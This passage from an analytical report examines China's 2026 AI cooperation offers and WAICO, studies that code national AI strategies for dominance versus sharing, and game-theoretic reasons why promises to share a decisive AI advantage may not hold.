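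Numbers arrived on 17 July 2026, when Xi opened that year's conference in person. In the speech, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and made three promises for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training programmes and seminars
- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of countries: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the main regional blocs of South-East Asia (ASEAN) and of Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC)
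- help for 30 countries to use MAZU, a weather-warning system that runs on AI

On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued a plan for AI cooperation with other countries. The Chinese text in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026) includes offers to provide affordable computing services to developing countries, share general-purpose models and basic algorithms, and support countries that adapt open-source models to local needs. These offers come closer to the principle than anything in Xi's list, but the commission gave no amounts.

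The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is meant to be a permanent institution for these efforts. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, the ministry reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). China was the first to ratify, and there were 38 founding members by then, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

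SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as open to any state, with a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's priorities are to train people and widen access to AI, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the United Nations. The commission's plan does not mention WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

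### How far the offers go

The 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year for the entire developing world. Even if they all went to WAICO's 37 founding members other than China, each country would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry learn to buy and regulate AI, but it would not be enough to staff a national laboratory. Training is still the part of Xi's offer that best fits a right to *develop* AI, because people keep their skills whatever happens to relations with Beijing.

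MAZU may do more good sooner. Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, named it as the kind of project that brings results in the near term. A flood warning can save lives in a country with no AI industry. But MAZU is a finished product for a single purpose, and a country that receives it is using AI that somebody else developed.

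Developing advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power, and China has offered to help other countries get it only through the unspecified services in the commission's plan. At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, Caixin Global reported. China may not have much to spare, since American export controls prevent its own companies from buying advanced chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites an estimate that China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025, against at least $350 billion for four American companies. Another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion, still far below the American one.

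It has also not promised that Chinese companies will publish the weights of their best models. They have released many, and the commission wants more sharing, but a country that planned its industry around the next model would depend on a company's decision to publish it.

The largest omission from the agreement, as SESEC summarises it, is any vote for members on how Chinese companies build AI or how the Chinese state uses it. Members may influence what WAICO does through its Council, but if China gained a decisive advantage, their membership would give them no say over the AI systems behind it.

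Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies writes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little is known about how WAICO will operate or who will fund it. So far she sees mostly a "container" for projects that China was already running with individual countries. That was a fair description in August, weeks after the signing, and a new organisation should be given some time. China's offers also compare reasonably well with those of the United States, which mainly proposes to sell its AI to other countries. They look small beside China's call for equal rights to develop AI because that principle is so ambitious.

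### Open weights as policy

China's biggest contribution to other countries' AI so far has come from its companies. Most Chinese laboratories publish the weights of their models, and Luong counts more than 100,000 models that developers worldwide have derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Paid access to Chinese models also usually costs less. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored the same on a combined index of ability, cost $4.81.

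China's cabinet, the State Council, called for a flourishing open-source ecosystem in its August 2025 policy on spreading AI through the economy (*Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025). Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models and that three provincial-level governments have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half.

Chinese laboratories also have a self-interested reason to release their models openly. When many people use and modify a model, its makers learn from the results, and more people then adopt it. This helps laboratories that are short of chips stay near the frontier. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness out of preference or necessity. If it was necessity, China might stop sharing its models once it had a decisive advantage, because it would no longer need outsiders to improve them.

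Openness may not last even that long. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China gives two reasons. Larger models cost more to train, so companies will be tempted to keep them closed and charge for them, and more capable models are more dangerous to release. The economist Alicia García Herrero makes the commercial point more strongly in the CEIAS collection, arguing that when anyone can use the weights, "no one can charge a durable premium". Xi still backed open source in his speech, although media reports suggested that China might restrict foreign access to some models.

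### What Chinese leaders plan at home

China's domestic texts have a more competitive tone. In 2017 the State Council published a plan, which included military uses, to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI was a way to gain the initiative in global technological competition. Leaders hear from experts at these sessions, and outsiders see only summaries, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in the DigiChina forum.

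China's leaders have emphasized different aims of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, to domestic and foreign audiences. The party leadership's proposals for the plan called for China to seize the "commanding heights" in applying AI to industry. Xi told foreign guests in Shanghai that the plan would provide "immense opportunities for the international community". China could do both, since a country can dominate an industry and still be a good place to do business.

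Much of China's domestic policy is about using AI rather than building the most powerful system. *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), which the State Council issued in August, calls for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also calls for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Luong adds that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI that raises productivity, and does not necessarily mean a system that rivals the human mind.

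This supports Rendall and colleagues' view that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But widespread use of AI could also lead to a decisive advantage. Luong describes a feedback loop in Chinese factories, much like the one in Sytsma's economic model, in which AI produces data that companies can use to improve it. If the loop is strong enough, China could gain a commanding lead without announcing a race.

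Chinese military writers are more direct about wanting superiority. They use the term "intelligentized" warfare for fighting in which AI helps to find targets, coordinate drones and speed up commanders' decisions. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". These statements show that Beijing expects AI to help decide wars, but they are not evidence of an unusual plan for conquest, because American strategists expect much the same and want the same advantages.

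China can hold all these aims without contradicting the initiative. It can want every country to be allowed to develop AI and still want to lead, and a call for prudence in military AI does not forbid building it. A conflict would arise if sharing threatened China's lead. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trained a model far better than any other. The principle of open-source sharing would be a reason to publish the weights, but the army and the planners who want the commanding heights would have strong reasons to keep them secret. The exception for "sensitive" technology suggests that the weights would be kept secret. Xi also told his audience in Shanghai to oppose placing one country's security above that of others, but a decisive military lead would place the security of whichever country held it above that of the rest.

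### The case for Beijing's position

Beijing's argument starts from the fact that most countries have no leading AI company and little part in writing the rules. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says that AI is advancing rapidly while governance is fragmented and developing countries are badly under-represented. At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

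Xi warned of a "new historical injustice". The phrase presumably recalls the industrial revolution, when the countries that industrialised first came to dominate those that had not, including China. On this view, American chip controls and Amodei's coalition would repeat the pattern. A few rich countries would gain the lead, deny others the means to catch up, and then offer them the benefits on terms they did not help set. Some of the excluded governments might use AI to repress their people, but chip controls also hold back their countries' hospitals and universities.

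Beijing can also point out that governments can keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded, whereas Washington ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from two of its models in June 2026. Blablová thinks such abrupt changes in American policy might make China seem the "more stable, predictable, and cooperative partner". An equal right to develop AI could also reduce the risk of domination, because a country that cannot obstruct its rivals will find it harder to gain a decisive advantage and harder still to keep one.

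This is a strong argument against excluding poor countries from AI, but much weaker evidence of what China would do if it were ahead. China was behind in chips and in the best models when it proposed the initiative, and whoever is behind has the most to gain from a rule against obstruction. Meta's openness is weak evidence for the same reason. Nobody knows whether China would keep to the principle if it took the lead, because it has not yet been ahead.

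### Dependence, Taiwan and the Global South

Contributors to DigiChina's forum doubt that the offer is as equal as it sounds. Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open-source models as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on Chinese technology, and WAICO as a way to steer the Global South towards that technology. Open weights partly reduce this dependency, but a downloaded model will become outdated, and its users may need Chinese chips, cloud services and engineers to keep up. Blablová expects Chinese norms and standards to spread through this infrastructure rather than through documents. A country could protect itself by using models from several suppliers and training its own engineers. The 5,000 places would help a little with that training.

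Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, points to Taiwan, which is developing a language model to depend less on Chinese data and models. The model is based on Taiwan's own government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and the traditional characters that mainland China has replaced with simpler ones. Xi said AI should not erode this kind of cultural diversity, yet Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. Chinese officials could reply that the initiative grants rights to countries and that they do not consider Taiwan one. That would make their position consistent, but it would also mean that Beijing can decide who has the right, so anyone who might have a sovereignty dispute with a more powerful China would have little reason to rely on it.

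Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes a related argument in the CEIAS collection, that China's emphasis on sovereignty in practice means deferring to governments that control information. Beijing would answer that outsiders should not choose another country's political system. Many governments agree, which helps explain the offer's appeal, but this answer does not help people whose governments censor them.

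The remaining doubt is about China's wish to lead the Global South while claiming to belong to it. Costigan thinks the claim to belong is becoming harder to sustain as China's economic power grows, and that nothing in the official texts will convince anyone that Beijing would put its promises of equality above its political preferences. Leading is not wrong in itself, since somebody has to pay for training and weather warnings. China, which hosts WAICO, could answer Costigan's doubt by accepting a decision in which the other members overruled it, but there has been little occasion for this so far.

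Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of countries join before taking the organisation seriously. The founding membership has since grown from 29 to 38. SESEC's list of the first 37 includes Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Malaysia, which are not obliged to follow Beijing. The list does not include India or any member of the European Union.

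## What studies of national strategies find about dominance and sharing

Most of the American texts are about winning, while the Chinese texts addressed to foreigners are about equal rights. Because a handful of documents can mislead, researchers have also coded dozens of national strategies at a time, a method known as content analysis. The most relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 find that most governments want to lead in AI, and that American documents are more confrontational than Chinese ones. None of the main studies from those years directly measures whether strategies favor dominance or sharing.

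### How researchers do such a study

Researchers first choose which texts to study, sometimes from an existing collection. AGORA, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a large collection of AI laws and policies. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) used 947 of its documents. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used the 883 that remained after excluding documents from foreign governments and private companies. Because so many remained, a random sample from AGORA would be mostly American. AGORA's editors tag each document by content, and a second editor is supposed to check the tags. No second editor has yet checked those on the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

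The next step is to write a codebook, a set of rules for what counts as an instance of each theme. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes a program for finding the language of AI competition in news articles. Under its rules, a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook in language-processing contests counts, but one about the US-China trade war making China stronger does not, because it isn't about AI.

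People or a language model can apply the codebook. A topic model instead finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without a codebook. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, ran one on 213 AI strategy documents. Researchers set the number of groups and then interpret them. If "leadership", "allies" and "partners" formed a group, the model's output would not show whether the group was about dominance or cooperation.

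Finally, researchers test reliability by having two people code the same passages separately. Some of their agreement will be due to chance, which a statistic called kappa corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 10 passages out of 100 as "sharing" and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with more than two coders. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used it to compare 13 language models with three human coders who followed the same instructions. A high score shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but the rule itself may be bad.

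### How many governments want to lead

The largest recent count, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), covers 74 national strategies from 2017 to 2025. Faveri and Bhasin coded the strategies by hand, marking each theme as present or absent and keeping the passage that justified the decision, but they do not report how well coders agreed. Becoming an AI leader was a goal in 59 strategies, human rights in 23 and national security in 15.

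Not all of the 59 strategies are plans for dominance. The codebook has an entry for regional leadership, and Kenya, for example, hopes to become Africa's leading AI hub. The codebook also lists international cooperation in three places, one of them under the goal of becoming a leader, but Faveri and Bhasin give no total for it. Their results therefore can't show whether governments that want to lead are less willing to share.

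In *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, Azin and Zandhessami (2025) found international collaboration in 65 percent of strategies and national security in 45 percent. The kappas were 0.78 and 0.72 respectively, which most researchers would consider good. But they describe their sample only as "15-20" strategies. The percentages fit a sample of 20, in which case they represent 13 and 9 strategies. Their share for national security is more than twice that of Faveri and Bhasin, so the choice of texts and coding rules clearly has a large effect on the results.

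In 2026, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, growth and public services, in *How countries write their AI futures*. None of the themes concerns power over other countries. The United States was grouped with Bangladesh and Brazil, and China with India and Japan. A country's group can depend heavily on which text is scored. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and they write that its legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group.

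### American and Chinese rhetoric

*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) is the study closest to the question of dominance and sharing. It analyzes 81 official American, Chinese and European Union documents from 2016 to mid-2023 as stories, each with a setting, protagonists and a plot. In the American story, the United States is a leader under challenge that must win the AI race, or at least not lose it, to keep its global leadership and military superiority. In the Chinese story, China catches up with the United States and then overtakes it, though the public documents focus more on the economy and society than on military uses. In the EU story, the EU is content to be one leader among several.

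Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues also found that partnerships with the Global South are central to China's narrative, as a way to avoid international isolation. If they are right, China's offers to share are part of its competition with the United States, and a researcher who had to classify its strategy as either "dominance" or "sharing" would miss the connection.

In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) examined 34 Chinese, American and EU strategy papers to see whether governments treat AI as a zero-sum contest or as something from which all can gain. All three wavered between the two views. The United States tended to define success as an advantage over others, while the EU mostly favoured cooperation. PEASEC, their research group, describes a middle ground in which opportunities to cooperate across borders exist "but are rarely used".

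A third comparison, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), found more common ground, partly because it asked a different question. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues coded 44 American and Chinese government and company documents line by line, using an adapted version of AGORA's tags. Two authors independently judged how far the countries' positions overlapped and settled disagreements by discussion, without calculating a formal measure of agreement. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, a country can agree that AI should be reliable and still want to be the only one with the best AI. The paper also reviews earlier work that is more relevant here, which found that both countries aspire to distribute AI's benefits equitably.

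American companies have also promoted the language of rivalry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the "Oversight of AI" hearings in Congress in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a recurring theme that industry representatives frequently invoked. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. His conclusion is compatible with the competitive tone of China's own documents, because a government can want to overtake the United States in AI without planning to build superintelligence.

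These comparisons are somewhat dated. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues stopped at mid-2023, Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and the papers that Schmid and colleagues quote date from 2017 to 2021. None covers the Action Plan or Xi's offers of July 2026.

### One passage under four coding rules

Whether a study classifies a strategy as dominance or sharing can depend heavily on its coding rules. The Action Plan, for example, aims to turn American advantage into an "enduring global alliance". A coder could call this dominance, because the United States would use its lead to secure a lasting position, or sharing, because allies would receive American AI. The table compares this aim with the Chinese initiative's statement that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI".

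| Coding rule | American passage | Chinese passage | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one code, for the main aim | Dominance | Sharing | The countries are opposites |
| Code as sharing if other countries would have AI | Sharing | Sharing | The countries are the same |
| Use every code that fits | Dominance and sharing | Sharing | They overlap, but only one seeks dominance |
| Record who would get what | Access for allies, mostly by buying it | A right for every state, with nothing supplied | They make different kinds of offer |

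All four rules are defensible, and two careful coders could agree perfectly using any of them. The first leaves out the exports and so exaggerates the contrast, and the second obscures that the United States would exclude its adversaries. The fourth takes the most work but is the most useful, because it separates the government's motive from what other countries would receive.

The classification depends just as much on which Chinese text a researcher chooses. If the researcher replaced the initiative with the party leadership's call to seize the "commanding heights" in applying AI to industry, the first rule would classify both countries under dominance.

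### What a count of "AGI" can establish

Counting words avoids most of these judgements. The abbreviation "AGI" appears twelve times in the roughly 430 words of OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and twice in the nearly 1,100 words of the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. The rate fell from about 28 per thousand words to about 2.

Even this simple count can go wrong. AGORA's copy of the Charter includes summaries by AGORA's editors that also mention AGI, so a program that counted the whole page would overcount. A search for "AGI" also misses Altman's references to "truly general AI" and "superintelligence" in the 2026 text. Including them would raise the 2026 count to four, which would still be a large drop.

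OpenAI used the term much less in one document than in the other, but the reason isn't clear from the count. A TechRadar writer noticed how few references to AGI there were and asked whether the race for it was still happening. But by August, OpenAI was again setting goals for AGI, and Altman was predicting that it would arrive within months.

The count also cannot show whether OpenAI's promises became weaker. Two of the Charter's twelve mentions are in the paragraph with the pledge to stop competing with another project and assist it. Altman left out that pledge in 2026. Its loss matters far more than the loss of two mentions, but those two are counted like any others. Both texts do include the mission to benefit all of humanity.

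The result also depends on which words a researcher counts. Mentions of "humanity" fall from four to one, which might suggest that OpenAI has become less generous, but mentions of "everyone" rise from none to seven, which might suggest the opposite. A researcher should therefore choose the words before counting them, and then read the sentences in which they occur.

### Translation, foreign readers and conduct

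Translation can change a study's results before researchers begin coding the documents. Faveri and Bhasin excluded 11 strategies because they were not in English. Siddiqui and colleagues read their documents in the original languages. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of the Gulf monarchies' strategies, used a glossary of AI terms in English and Arabic.

A glossary is not always enough, because equivalent words can have different associations. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near each other in American, Chinese and EU policy texts from 2023 to 2025. For two words x and y, their score is

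NPMI = log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −log p(x,y)

where p(x,y) is the probability of finding both words in the same stretch of 15 words. The score is 0 if they occur together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always do. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the closest word to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24). An English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security", and a coder who reads only the translation may attribute that choice to Beijing.

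Another weakness is that governments write some texts for foreign readers. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Guo and Zhang included the Global AI Governance Initiative. Both choices are reasonable, but the initiative is an appeal to other governments, which makes it hard to compare with the Action Plan, which mostly gives tasks to American agencies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* suggests that China's cooperative language is probably a mixture of real conviction and diplomatic strategy. Content analysis cannot separate the two, because diplomats can write the same sentence whether or not they mean it.

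The most serious weakness of these studies is that they do not compare the language of strategies with what governments do. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, concludes that strategies show what institutions aspire to, but that further evidence is needed to establish what they do. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) partly addresses this gap by using a trained classifier to compare related Chinese AI policies from 1980 to 2024, including provincial documents that implement national policy. However, officials may not carry out the provincial plans.

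The most direct attempt to link language to later policy is a work of journalism, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. According to the article, the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and policymakers then settled on using chips to slow China down. The timing only partly supports this account. Siddiqui and colleagues date the first controls on semiconductor exports to 2020, so the idea may have helped to justify tighter controls but cannot explain why controls began.

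Governments also depart from their own rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a determined race for dominance. Researchers could better test whether rhetoric predicts action by coding what a government had said before each such decision, using the codes to predict the decision, and counting how often the predictions were right.

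## Why a promise made before an advantage may not hold after it

Even if researchers could predict governments' actions from their words, their evidence would come from governments that have rivals. A government or company with a decisive advantage would have no rivals able to stop it. Economists and political scientists have long studied promises that the maker later gains a reason to break, mostly in cases of war, patents and inflation. They have found that such promises can fail even when the maker is sincere.

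### A condition for keeping a promise

Suppose that keeping a promise will cost the holder of an advantage c. If it breaks the promise, others will punish it with probability q, and the punishment will cost it L. Let v be the value that the holder itself puts on keeping its word. It will keep the promise if

qL + v ≥ c

In an illustrative case, c is 30 and L is 50. A company with strong competitors and a watchful government might face a q of 0.8, which makes the expected penalty for breaking its promise 40. That is more than c, so the promise holds even if v is zero. If a decisive advantage then cuts q to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 10, and the promise holds only if v is at least 20.

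The company's character is the same in both cases. Outsiders could not learn much about it from the company's earlier record, because at q = 0.8 a company with no scruples would have behaved just as well.

An advantage may also make some promises easier to keep and others harder. A company that earned most of the world's income could give away a tenth of it with little sacrifice, so a promise to share the proceeds might become easier to keep. A promise to give others decision rights would probably become harder to keep, because a veto over a system that can overrule everyone is worth far more than a veto over a chatbot.

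### What words and sacrifices reveal

Outsiders would want to know v because so much would depend on it, and the obvious way to find out is to ask. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and can lie freely. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know before acting. The sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything if the two sides have identical interests, and the receiver learns nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

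In the standard example, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the facts. Let it be the amount of freedom from regulation that a company deserves. Only the company knows the number, and the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants to grant exactly that amount, while the company wants b more. If the company could name any figure, it would exaggerate. But it can credibly say "low" or "high" if the dividing line is at

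1/2 − 2b

When b is 0.1, the line is at 0.3. The public responds to "low" by granting 0.15 and to "high" by granting 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. A company on the line wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so it has no reason to lie. When b reaches 0.25, the line is at zero and the public learns nothing.

A vague promise, such as that AGI will benefit all of humanity, is therefore not always evasive, since a sceptical public might not believe much more than that anyway. But governments and companies that hope to control AGI want a great deal of freedom, and one that planned to keep everything for itself would make the same promise as one that planned to share.

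Even a true statement may fail to convince. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and Russia did go to war. The political scientist James Fearon recounts in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that such warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. Days before the foreign minister's warning, Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

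Talk is more informative when lying carries a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case between cheap talk and statements that cannot be false. A costly signal goes further because the sender loses something whether or not it is lying. But an insincere party will weigh that loss against what it would gain by being believed, and it might accept almost any loss to gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business after refusing the Pentagon's terms. A loss that large rules out many ordinary reasons for pretending, but it does not rule out pretending in order to gain a decisive advantage.

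### Promises that have already done their work

A company may make a promise sincerely and still find that its best course has changed once others have acted on that promise. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analysed it, using patents as one example. A government that promises inventors a temporary monopoly gets more inventions. But once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the moment would cancel the patent. Inventors who foresaw this would have less reason to invent.

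A promise to share the gains from a decisive AI advantage may attract idealistic staff, reassure regulators and persuade rivals that it is safe not to race. By the time the company or government that made the promise has its lead, these people have already done what it wanted. *Credible Commitments* points out that a threat has to be carried out if it fails, whereas a promise has to be kept if it succeeds. The leader would therefore have to share its gains just when it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

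Even a benevolent winner might break its promise. For example, it might decide that money it had promised to everyone would save more lives if spent on preventing pandemics. Kydland and Prescott wanted policymakers to follow rules because doing what is best at each moment leads to worse results overall when other people can anticipate it, not because they thought policymakers were "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem can arise even in a society of households with identical tastes.

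### When power shifts

Fearon's article is the classic account of the commitment problem between states. He imagined two states that know each other's motives perfectly and would both rather avoid a war, but one is growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have a strong incentive to break that promise once it is stronger. The other state may therefore attack first, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

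Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism inside countries, for example where one Congress cannot bind the next. He also derived a limit on credible promises. Let B be everything there is to divide, and M the amount that the stronger party could secure for itself by force. Nobody will believe that it will settle for less than M, so the most it can credibly offer everyone else is

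B − M

In Powell's model, v is zero because the parties put no value on keeping their word. If B is 100 and the stronger party could secure 40 by force, it can credibly offer up to 60, but if it could secure 95, it can offer only 5. Even a party that is certain to win can credibly promise the part of the prize that force would destroy, since it would lose that part anyway. But a party whose AI allowed it to impose its will without destroying anything could not credibly promise anything.

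The weaker party can foresee all this. Let d be the share of the prize that fighting would destroy, and Δ the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side does better to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to justify fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state that is close to building superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Nuclear weapons might prevent such a war, because under the formula no shift in power is large enough to justify fighting if it would destroy more than half of the prize. In that case, the declining side would stay at peace even though it could not rely on its rival's promises.

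People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their word to protect their reputations. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this incentive may fail. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a fair gunfight. The prospect of meeting again does not restrain them, because the victim of a successful ambush cannot retaliate. A company with an ordinary lead has reason to protect its reputation because it will need partners again next year, but a company with a permanent decisive advantage might never need them.

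### Whether a home audience would punish a broken promise

A government that no foreigner can punish may still answer to its own public. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that leaders who back down in a public confrontation incur "audience costs", which grow as the confrontation continues. If the same were true of promises to foreigners, an elected government would have a reason to keep its word even after it had surpassed every rival.

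Later evidence is discouraging. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including the Suez, Cuban missile and Iran hostage crises, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would clearly commit them, and the public cared more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Survey experiments do find that people disapprove of leaders who back down, but in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue that people may also be punishing the leader for threatening force in the first place.

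These studies are about threats, whereas a promise not to abuse an advantage is a promise of restraint. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that a public that values consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a 2021 replication in which citizens supported such a leader no less than one who had behaved consistently. A president who broke a promise to share AI with foreigners might also lose no support, especially since voters would keep the benefits that foreigners lost.

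Audience costs may exist in China too. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, in which respondents disapproved when the government did not carry out its threats or commitments. However, citizens who disapprove cannot vote the leadership out. Audience costs also cannot make a government's promises more credible to foreigners who do not know about them, a difficulty that *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) raises about threats.

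### Binding oneself in time

If a decisive advantage weakens courts, rivals and voters, a promise will depend on the holder's sincerity or on arrangements it made earlier. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, explains why a party might want to restrict itself. His example is a company's legal "right" to be sued, without which few people would lend it money. A party seeking a decisive advantage likewise gains from being punishable while it still needs other people's trust.

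A party cannot always make itself punishable for breaking a promise. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on the kidnapper, but they may find no way to make that promise binding. One solution is to change what the parties can do. For example, two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to make the island useless. Fearon similarly notes that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. In AI, the leading government or company could give other countries model weights, chips or datacentres before its lead became decisive. Those countries would not have to rely on the leader's later goodwill to keep what they received, though they would need enough of it to resist the leader.

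Contracts and laws can make a promise harder to break, but they leave power with the holder of the advantage. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before changes to economic rules take effect, which would make it nearly impossible to break a promise on impulse. The Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to share extraordinary profits, would work through contract. Both methods depend on a court or legislature that the holder cannot ignore, so they would make a promise more likely to hold only while such a body existed.

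Schelling also recommends dividing a large promise into small instalments, so that neither side risks more than one at a time. A company could give outsiders somewhat more say with each new generation of models, and the outsiders could withdraw their cooperation if the company stopped doing so. This would work best if the company's power grew gradually. If AI research suddenly accelerated, the company might gain a decisive advantage between two instalments and have no further reason to give outsiders more say.

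### Why statements might matter anyway

The theory so far treats a promise as words that a single decision-maker can later ignore. But organisations consist of many people, and a public statement can change who joins them. A company that promises to benefit humanity will attract some staff who care about that, and they can object, resign or alert the public if it breaks its word. Such staff raise both v and q. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI, show that such people can act on their convictions. But an insincere company would also like to recruit idealists, and advanced AI might let it manage without them. Amodei worries that governments could use AI to do without reluctant officials, and the same worry applies to companies and reluctant engineers.

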